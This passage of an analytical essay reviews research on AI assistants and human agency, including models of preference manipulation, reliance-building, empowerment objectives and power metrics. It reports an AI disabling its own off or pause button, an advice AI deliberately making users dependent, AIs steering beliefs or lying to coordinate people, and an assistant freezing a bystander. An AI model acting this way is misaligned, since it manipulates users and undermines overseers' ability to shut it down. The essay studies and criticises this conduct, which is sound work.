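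Other problems are harder to fix. The AI calculates the two terms separately but maximises their sum, so this is another utility function that includes agency, and someone has to decide how much it counts. Mitelut and colleagues also count only goals that promote well-being. Ruth's campaign for the rural hospital left her tired and poorer, so the assistant might see no reason to protect her chance to run it. The researchers add that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly make these evaluations, because people won't be able to follow the consequences of a very capable AI's actions. This would be a rather paternalistic way to protect Ruth's agency, because the assistant would be deciding which of her options are worth keeping.

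They accept that predicting the effects on everyone's options may be computationally intractable, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the meantime. This check would rule out enslaving Ruth but probably not steering her away from the village school. *Position* (2024), the version they presented at a machine-learning conference the following year, is a little more cautious. In its abstract, agency "may need to be separated" from other objectives, where the earlier abstract had "needs to be", although the new title includes "Must".

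### Four equally good choices

Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with simulations. In the first, a person repeatedly picks at random from four options, which all give an average reward of 1. An AI watches for 10,000 steps and estimates each option's value by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The table shows the share of the time that the AI ranks each option best, averaged over ten runs.

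| Chance of a payment | Size of payment | Average | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

The person is indifferent between the options, so a fair ranking would put each first 25 per cent of the time. The differences come from how the AI learns. When the rarest payment arrives, the estimate for that option jumps by about 10, then takes about 22 tries without a payment to fall below 1. Since a payment comes once in a hundred tries on average, the option leads roughly a fifth of the time. This does no harm in itself, because the AI is only watching.

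The next simulation has no AI, but random outside influences change how much the person values each option. After 10,000 steps she still chooses all four fairly often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing only one option.

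A push this small can have a large effect because it keeps going in the same direction. Random influences partly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one. If all 10,000 nudges favoured the same option, they would add up to 50 times one random influence. The AI also recommends whatever is already ahead, so each nudge makes the next one more likely to favour the same option.

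Mitelut and colleagues also tested two remedies. An AI that knew only the person's original values, and never updated them, narrowed her choices less, but it still narrowed them, presumably because it kept recommending the same thing. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of any option kept all the options in use. They call this a "trivial result", since the limit forbids the effect. They did not simulate the penalty in their own formula.

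The simulations show that a small, consistent influence can outweigh larger random ones. They do not show that an AI serving people's wants would learn to change them, because the researchers wrote the influence into the program, which raises the value the person places on whatever the AI recommends. The influence need not come from an AI. A friend who always suggested the same restaurant would have the same effect on someone this suggestible.

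The options are also equal by design, so the person has no reason to resist a nudge and loses nothing of value when she stops choosing the other three. Her total reward is much higher than without the AI, because she now values the remaining option so highly. Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result "catastrophic for humanity's future". But Ruth's options narrowed in a similar way when she trained as a pharmacist, which most people would call settling on a career, and nothing in the simulation distinguishes the two cases.

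### Whose wants count when wants change

To tell them apart, someone has to decide whether to judge by the wants Ruth had before the change or the ones she had after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her two requests conflict, so aiming to satisfy her preferences doesn't settle what the assistant should do. The assistant might also learn that Alice is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet and with the assistant, though her earlier self would be horrified.

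In the usual mathematical model, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores an action a that leads from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), in which θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ, and with it the score she would give the same event. The researchers call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan is best by the standards of every state of mind she could come to have.

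In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He currently never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. But if he did become one, he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present standard, and each later one scores 100 by his new standard. An AI that maximises the sum of these scores will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

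Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the standard. To see what each would permit, suppose Ruth now values a year of pharmacy at 8 and a year of management at 3. After two years of managing, she would value pharmacy at 4 and management at 10. Without the assistant, her wants would not change. The table compares leaving her alone for ten years with steering her into management.

| Standard | Left alone | Steered | Assistant's choice |
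|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is in each year | 80 | 86 | Steer |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 80 | 100 | Steer |
| Ruth as she is now | 80 | 30 | Leave alone |
| Ruth as she would have been each year without the assistant | 80 | 30 | Leave alone |
| Ruth in each year, but no plan may change her wants | 80 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| Ruth this year, ignoring later years | 8 | 3 | Leave alone |
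| One version of Ruth that the designer picks | 80 or 40 | 30 or 100 | Depends on the version |
| Every version of Ruth must like the plan at least as much as having no assistant | Allowed | Present Ruth objects | Leave alone |

The two standards that favour steering are close to those in common use. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over time use the first, since users click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

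Judging by present wants, which seems the obvious solution in Ruth's case, can keep people from changing. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, an AI that served his present wants would keep him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. It can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points a year by the standards he would then have.

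Giving an assistant a shorter planning horizon can reduce its incentive to change what people want. With Ruth's numbers, an assistant that counts her satisfaction year by year gains from steering her only if it plans for more than seven years. But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes people trust the site less later, so a system that ignores the later effect will use it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

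The last standard in the table is their own proposal. The assistant must choose a plan that passes the standard's test and that can't be improved for one version of Ruth without making things worse for another. No version of her would then have reason to prefer having no assistant. But every version she could become has a veto, including ones nobody would take as a guide. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. An assistant under this rule might be safe mainly because it is rarely allowed to help.

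Sometimes people want help changing. Suppose Ruth dreads speaking in public, but would come to love it after two unpleasant years of practice. The numbers could be the same as in the management case, yet many people would want the assistant to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues show this with different stories about the same mathematical model, and conclude that the "correct" standard may depend on facts the model leaves out. One such fact could be whether Ruth had asked the assistant to help her change. They suggest extending the model so that people can have preferences about how their own preferences change.

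Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious, and that there may be no simple solution. Their examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. In practice, an assistant would also have to estimate what Ruth would have wanted without it, which gets harder the longer she has used it. Still, people manage to help friends whose wants change, even though they have no theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

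### Advice that people come to rely on

An assistant can also gain control over Ruth's life without changing what she wants, if she follows its advice more and more often. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and after a year cannot find the way alone, though the driver's goals have not changed.

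Oberman's model asks when an AI that can only give advice would gain from making people depend on it. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. In each round the AI can give the most helpful answer, for which η is 0, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more reliant on the AI. Its reward is her approval, which in the model is higher when she already relies on it.

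In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance immediately loses the AI 0.1 points of approval. It also raises an independent person's ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round. The AI values each round 5 per cent less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade. In a 15-round session, a message in the first round gains back about 0.097 points, so it isn't worth sending. In a 16-round session, it gains back about 0.102 points, so the AI starts to build reliance. If the session has no limit, the AI's best plan is to build reliance for the first 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then give only helpful answers.

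Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. Checking before release that the AI has little influence gives no lasting protection, because its influence grows with use. Wiping its memory after short sessions removes the incentive to build reliance. A fixed cap on ε leaves some of that incentive but limits how much control the person can lose, though with these numbers the limit is meaningful only if the cap is below 5 per cent. Neither measure undoes what has already happened. Neither will get back the post at the village school if the assistant has talked Ruth out of it, or restore skills she has stopped practising.

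Oberman measures a person's power by what that person could still secure for themselves if the AI gave the worst possible advice. As Oberman notes, this is close to Pettit's idea of domination, because it counts power the AI may never use. In the model, the help an AI actually gives can offset some of the person's loss of power.

Oberman's argument is more precise than Mitelut and colleagues' because it gives the AI a reason to increase its influence, but that reason depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. The switch between 15 and 16 rounds results from the chosen numbers and isn't an estimate for any real assistant. The person in Oberman's model also either obeys the advice or does what she would have done anyway. She never uses the advice to make a better plan of her own, though much good advice works that way. Oberman leaves changes in people's wants to future work.

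### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the main model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

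They call an interaction disempowering if it leads people to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They would count a conversation in which the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a plot against him, or one in which it made many of a user's important decisions.

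Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

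Users usually asked for this guidance, such as whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to someone they were dating, and they often accepted the answer with little or no change. In some conversations the assistant supplied romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

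None of this directly measures how much agency people lost. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself; people who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, have GPS. They also say that someone can act very effectively on values that another person has manipulated. Their figures are therefore most relevant to the worry that people's beliefs and wants come from outside them, and least relevant to whether people have fewer options. They also had no comparison group, and without the assistant some of these users might have taken equally confident and mistaken advice from a friend.

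Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of the signs. But they were again above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, probably because people rarely give bad ratings for errors they haven't noticed.

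If companies train assistants on such ratings, they may be training them to take over decisions, as Mitelut and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Relying more heavily on the model's scores made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. On these prompts, the training signal was therefore less alarming than the users' ratings, but it did little to discourage disempowering answers.

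The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot explain the increase. Possible causes include newer models, changes in who leaves ratings, and a greater willingness to discuss personal problems with an AI.

### How assistants behave in tests

Researchers can separate the assistant's behaviour from the user's by giving many assistants the same requests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency. They had one AI model write 500 requests for each behaviour and another mark the answers, deducting points for specific faults. Average scores were low to moderate.

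| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing information before answering | 24% |
| Accept the user's values, however odd | 42% |
| Correct a false statement that the user has not asked about | 40% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Help a student think instead of giving the answer | 34% |
| Decline to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% |

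No company's models did well on everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall and on leaving decisions to users, with 60 per cent against 18 per cent for xAI's. But they did worst at accepting users' odd values, with 25 per cent against 56 per cent for Meta's. In the tests of odd values, a user might say she would rather have a palindrome in her address than a higher salary, and the assistant lost points for steering her towards the salary.

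Models do not seem to support agency better just because they are more capable. The newest models asked for missing information far more often than most older ones. But the best of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent or more for declining personal relationships, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 per cent. The newest models in the test (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus) date from 2025, and scores change so much between generations that these results are a poor guide to current assistants.

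It is also debatable whether all six behaviours support agency. In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide, says she will act on the answer, and gives a reason for asking, such as being under stress. An assistant scores highly if it declines. Mill might have approved of this, but the user has chosen how to decide, and the assistant refuses to go along with her choice for her own good. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases, and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

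A group of 468 people also marked 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the AI marker's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other human markers was only 0.32. The AI marker was therefore closer to the general view than most individuals were, but people agreed little with one another. Each test consisted of a single request, so the results cannot show whether people become more dependent over months.

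### Why users feel more capable

People who use assistants every day often feel that they have gained agency. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Google or for a research firm, and Google paid for the study. Participants kept video diaries of their chatbot use, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours each in their homes and offices.

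Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their lives. They said chatbots helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their feelings and deal with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions. This sense of what they could do with their lives is broader than the sense of agency that psychologists measure. Some participants linked it to concrete results. One woman in Singapore believed that preparing emails and meetings with a chatbot had won her more respect at work and higher pay.

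Mistakes did little to put them off. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to prepare it herself. She kept using the chatbot, and felt that chatbots had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent and had helped her to leave a religious cult.

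People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, and they also used chatbots for the widest range of personal matters. One of them said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". People who doubted themselves tended to defer to the chatbot. Lila, for example, kept revising her work emails with its help, blamed herself for the wasted time and believed whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write. Some people with secure lives and confidence in their own judgement reported no gain.

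Beacock and colleagues do not conclude that these people really had more agency. People might become more confident without gaining new skills, and a short-term gain might weaken their abilities later. One participant caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Since the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots daily, they would have missed anyone who had tried one, felt less capable and stopped. But at least some of the gains are real. Someone who understands her son's diagnosis well enough to question his doctors can do something she couldn't do before, even if a chatbot taught her.

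One study finds that people feel more capable and another finds conversations that could mislead them, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. Both findings could be true of the same person. A man who sends messages that a chatbot wrote may feel much more able to manage his relationships while doing less and less of the managing himself. No one has yet shown how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to give assistants to some people and not to others, then later test what each group could do alone.

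### What users have agreed to

The strongest reply to these worries is that nobody forces people to use an assistant. Many of Beacock and colleagues' participants understood the risks well and had decided that the benefits outweighed them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions. Following advice can be a use of agency, as when someone hires a lawyer. An assistant that refused to advise such people would overrule their choice about how to live.

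This reply works best where people know what they are getting and can stop. Ruth can agree to let an assistant write her job applications, notice that she is losing the ability to write them herself, and decide whether she minds. The reply is less convincing when the assistant's advice has given her false beliefs, because she cannot object to an error she doesn't know about. It is weakest when the assistant has shifted her preferences. If two years of encouragement have made Ruth want to be a manager, she will probably approve of the encouragement, but she might have approved just as much of a different career if the assistant had encouraged that.

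It would be better to ask Ruth beforehand. She could tell the assistant that she wants to become less afraid of public speaking and that it should leave her other ambitions alone. But she might still change her mind. Alice also gave clear instructions in advance, and when she later wanted fast food, the assistant had to choose between those instructions and her new wish. Current assistants would mostly follow Alice's latest decision, because their rules tell them to respect users' choices. Those rules stop an assistant from holding Alice to her earlier instructions, but they don't protect her if the assistant itself caused her to change her mind.

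## Whether human power can be made the objective instead of welfare

An assistant that serves Ruth's wants has to find out what they are and decide which ones count when they change. To avoid both tasks, some researchers propose that an AI should increase what people are able to do and leave the choice of aims to them. If Ruth could get any of ten jobs, the assistant would not need to know which one she wanted, and it would gain nothing by talking her into one of them. Mitelut and colleagues similarly penalised lost options, but they added the penalty to a score for serving people's intentions. The bolder proposal drops that score and makes people's power the whole objective.

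### Empowerment as channel capacity

The oldest measure of power in this field comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Engineers call anything that carries messages a channel, and its capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv treated the world itself as a channel. An agent's actions are the message that goes in, and the later state of the world is the message that comes out. They called the capacity of this channel the agent's empowerment:

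E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is what the agent does, and S′ is the state some fixed time later. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I, is the information the actions give about the later state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not what it actually does.

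Suppose Ruth can press one of four buttons, and each gives her a different job. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four make her head pharmacist, it is 0, however good the job is. It is also 0 if a lottery decides her job whichever button she presses. If there are only two buttons, and each gives her the other button's job 10 per cent of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. An assistant that maximised this number would have a strong reason to keep her choices effective, but none to guarantee her a career.

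### Assistants that clear the way

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built an assistant on this idea and tested it with real users, which they believe nobody had done before. They describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person past them, but a robot that raises empowerment would move the objects and let the person walk. In another example, a robot controls four doors and wrongly guesses that someone wants door B when she wants door C. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both. It leaves A shut because she could not fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

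In a simulation, Du and colleagues surrounded a person with four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the person's goal from two candidates, it always succeeded, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. When any square might be the goal, it succeeded only half the time. Sometimes it put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The assistant that raised empowerment had no information about the goal and succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps. Raising empowerment also led to more successful landings in a test where real users had to land a simulated spacecraft. That test used a rough substitute for empowerment because the real quantity takes too long to calculate.

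Being able to reach many states is useful to a person only if they want some of those states. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) studied when empowerment goes together with getting what one wants. They used "effective empowerment", which measures the information in a person's actions as they actually behave, rather than the maximum possible. They proved that its square root is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so a person with high effective empowerment must, on average, get much of what they want.

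The proof assumes that the person usually chooses better actions over worse ones, that every state is reachable, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that people's wants are spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption is the least realistic. Ruth cares a great deal about where she works and not at all about the order of the pens on her desk, even though there are far more arrangements of pens than there are jobs.

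In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI coding assistants. They started from a familiar complaint that these assistants write a useful beginning and then carry on into decisions the programmer wanted to make. They reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little empowerment at that moment, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop. They used a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of code in human-written programs was, then trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold.

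Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with a strong alternative and preferred it 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small and the tasks were short, but it shows that an assistant can be more useful because it leaves some work undone. Outside programming, predictability is a less reliable guide to what an assistant should do for someone. Anyone who knew Ruth could have predicted that she would campaign for the rural hospital, but she would still have wanted to make that decision herself.

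### Counting the goals a person could reach

Empowerment doesn't account for people's goals or the mistakes they make in pursuing them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that includes both. Their inspiration is Sen's capability approach, which measures how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

A goal, for them, is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as "Ruth teaches at the village school". Her capability to reach goal g is

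C(g) = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(g) one step later

If events end without Ruth reaching the goal, C(g) is 0. Her capability is therefore the probability that she would succeed if she tried, multiplied by γ for each step of delay. The AI calculates it from a model of how people with that goal really behave, including their errors, habits and social norms. It does not infer which goal Ruth has.

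Her individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes goals a person can achieve reliably count for more than goals they can achieve only unreliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table uses that value and no discounting for delay.

| What happens if Ruth pursues a job | Sum of squared capabilities | Her power |
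|---|---|---|
| She gets whichever of four jobs she pursues | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| She gets one particular job, whatever she pursues | 1 | 0 bits |
| She has an even chance of getting whichever of four jobs she pursues | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| A lottery gives her one of four jobs, whatever she pursues | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | −2 bits |

The second row describes Ruth's situation with the assistant that made her head pharmacist whatever she did. The third row's score is harder to accept, since many people would rather have a 50% chance of getting whichever of four careers they choose than be sure of one they did not choose. With an exponent close to 1, the third row would score almost 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham choose an exponent of 2 partly for its symmetry: the score is 2 in the first row, where the outcome depends entirely on Ruth, and −2 in the last, where it depends entirely on chance.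 This symmetry is not evidence of how much people value reliability.

For a whole population, they add up individual power in a way that favours the weak:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ is 1 and Ruth and her sister have 4 bits between them. If each has 2, P is 1. If one has 3 and the other 1, P drops to 0.68, and if one has all 4, P is −0.09. The formula also gives great weight to a person's last bit of choice. If both sisters have 1 bit and Ruth loses hers, no gain to her sister can make up for it. With ξ at 2, gains to three other people could not make up for it either. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

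The AI then adds up P over future times and possible futures, counting periods of low power and uncertain prospects against a plan. Finally it chooses an action a at random, with

probability of a ∝ 2^(β × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power it expects to follow from a. If β is 1, an action worth one bit more than another is twice as likely. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They prefer it to always taking the action with the highest score, because that action may owe its score to an error in the AI's model or to some part of power that the formula misses. This is the danger behind Goodhart's law, and soft maximisation resembles quantilisation as a remedy, although it has no set of trusted, ordinary plans to choose from.

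### How such an AI would probably behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out what their formula implies in several small mathematical examples. They have not yet tested it on people, so the implications below are predictions.

The AI would limit how many options it offers. Suppose Ruth is looking through a list of job vacancies and is more likely to miss the one she wants if the list is longer. With an exponent of 2, the best length is about e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably she picks. If b is 2, the best length is about six vacancies. She would find the one she wants 60 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent on a list of twenty. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead make the list as long as possible. But someone or something must still decide which six vacancies Ruth sees, and a formula that treats all goals alike gives no basis for choosing them.

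The assistant would also ask for confirmation. Suppose Ruth wants it to accept one of two job offers, but has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer each time it asks, and each step of delay reduces her capability to get the job she wants by 1 per cent. If the assistant acts on her first answer, that capability is 0.891. If it asks again, and starts over whenever her answers differ, her capability rises to 0.964. Asking a third time lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay. So the assistant does best by asking for one confirmation. It has a further reason to check before doing anything irreversible, because an irreversible action ends her power to change her mind. It would still obey in the end, because otherwise she could not reach her goal at all.

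The assistant would make binding commitments where it could. Ruth can plan better if she knows how the assistant will respond, so a promise increases her power even if the assistant would have behaved the same way without it. Courts follow precedent for much the same reason, and Yudkowsky's stable rules would have a similar benefit. The proof assumes that Ruth reasons perfectly and that the assistant cannot break its word.

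An AI that maximises human power may disable its own off switch. Suppose Ruth has 100 bits of power with the assistant running and 90 without it. A pause button gives her an extra option, and pressing it removes the assistant's help only until she presses it again. Pressing a button that destroys the assistant would permanently reduce her power by 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham find that, in most versions of this example, the AI would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. With these numbers, it would disable the pause button too if it expected her to press it more than about one time in eleven.

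They say it is not clear whether this is undesirable, since the AI would refuse only when refusing increased people's total power. On Pettit's account it clearly is undesirable, because citizens must be able to remove a government they no longer want, even one that would have served them well.

Heitzig and Potham also suspect, but have not proved, that the AI might sometimes mislead people about one another. Suppose each of Ruth's neighbours would join her campaign for the rural hospital only if the others did. The assistant could tell each of them that the rest had already agreed. The hospital would stay open and they would all have more options, but they would have acted on a lie. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI believes about them. Someone would have to decide how large to make this penalty, as with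 the penalty for steering Ruth.

### Influence over things nobody cares about

Since there are now two measures of power, it matters whether an AI that raised one would also raise the other. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect them through a third quantity. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

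floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

If Ruth reliably gets whatever she pursues, an observer can infer her goal from what she gets, so high individual power guarantees that events reveal a certain amount about her goal. Her goal affects events only through her actions, so events cannot reveal more about it than her actions do. Her actions, in turn, cannot carry more information than the most informative actions available to her.

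Maximising a person's empowerment can leave her unable to reach any of her goals. In one counterexample, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks every goal but gives her a board of seven switches. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches but lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would act like the first assistant. Similarly, it might give Ruth full control of the lighting, furniture and music in an office she could never leave.

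The other counterexample is an interface that always delivers the wrong result. Ruth has two buttons, one for the school and one for the hospital, and each works 90 per cent of the time. An observer who sees where she ends up gains 0.9 bits of information about what she wanted. If someone swaps the wires, the observer still gains 0.9 bits, because her arrival at the hospital now shows that she wanted the school. Her empowerment is also unchanged, but she never gets what she wants. Someone who used the buttons every day would soon learn to press the other one, but people make many important choices only once.

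Individual power gives the right answer in both cases because it counts only goals that a person would actually reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself, although Heitzig helped to design the one that does best. They warn that an AI maximising individual power could game the choice of which goals to count. If its list included a hundred versions of a hospital job, one for each ward and shift pattern, and only one entry for the village school, closing off the school would reduce Ruth's power by only about 0.014 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest that every possible state of the AI's model could count as a goal. That makes the list less arbitrary, but the result depends on how finely the model describes hospitals and schools.

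The measure also treats all goals on its list as equal. Ruth would have 2 bits of power if she could be sure of getting any of four jobs she would hate, but only 1 bit if she could be sure of getting either of two she would love. An assistant that doesn't know what she wants has no reason to rank these the other way. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight. This would stop the four hated jobs from scoring higher. It could also bring back an incentive to change what Ruth wants, since the assistant could raise its score by getting her to want whatever was easiest to reach.

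### Other people's power

Giving Ruth more power can take power from someone else. If her assistant gets her first refusal on every pharmacy post in the county, other pharmacists have fewer jobs to choose from. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated worlds. Each was a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They generated 400 layouts and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

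One study compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that worked out the user's goal and helped them achieve it. The study also varied what the assistant could do.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
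| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore combines two results. When the assistant maximised empowerment, it disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts. The 96 per cent figure comes from the assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random. For the two weaker kinds of assistant, the difference between the columns could be chance.

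Aiming at empowerment did less damage to others than serving a known goal, at least when the assistant was powerful, but it still did a good deal of damage. In some layouts the assistant stayed on the square that the bystander wanted. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, since letting the bystander out did nothing for the user. These are very simple worlds, and the simulated people could not learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it.

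The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too, so in a further experiment Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where maximising only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their own goals less often. Heitzig and Potham's total also gives priority to whoever has the least power. Under that objective, Ruth's assistant might spend much of its time helping strangers. That would be fair, but few people would pay for such an assistant.

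### Sleep, death and choosing to have less power

People do not always want as much power as they can get. *Optimizing for Agency?*, a question posted on an internet forum, imagines a superintelligence that gives everyone as much control as possible over an area around them. If someone wants a burrito, a drone brings one. If one person wants to build a house in a field that another wants to keep, the AI helps them negotiate without manipulating either. The post also raises the problem that such an AI might stop people from sleeping or dying because both reduce their agency, even though forbidding either would reduce it too.

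Sleep is an easier case than death. An AI that considered only the present moment would keep Ruth awake, but one that added up her power over the coming weeks would let her sleep, because an exhausted pharmacist can achieve very little. Counting her future power makes the case of death harder. Suppose Ruth could reach any of 1,024 goals, which gives her 10 bits of power, and one of them is to end her life if she becomes incurably ill. The AI would block that goal, because doing so reduces her power by only about 0.001 bits, while her death would remove all of it for as long as she might otherwise have lived.

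Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts they most probably won't use those means. The option would then be open mainly to people who didn't want to take it. Pettit would call this freedom favour-dependent, like that of a slave whose master lets him go only where the master was going to send him anyway.

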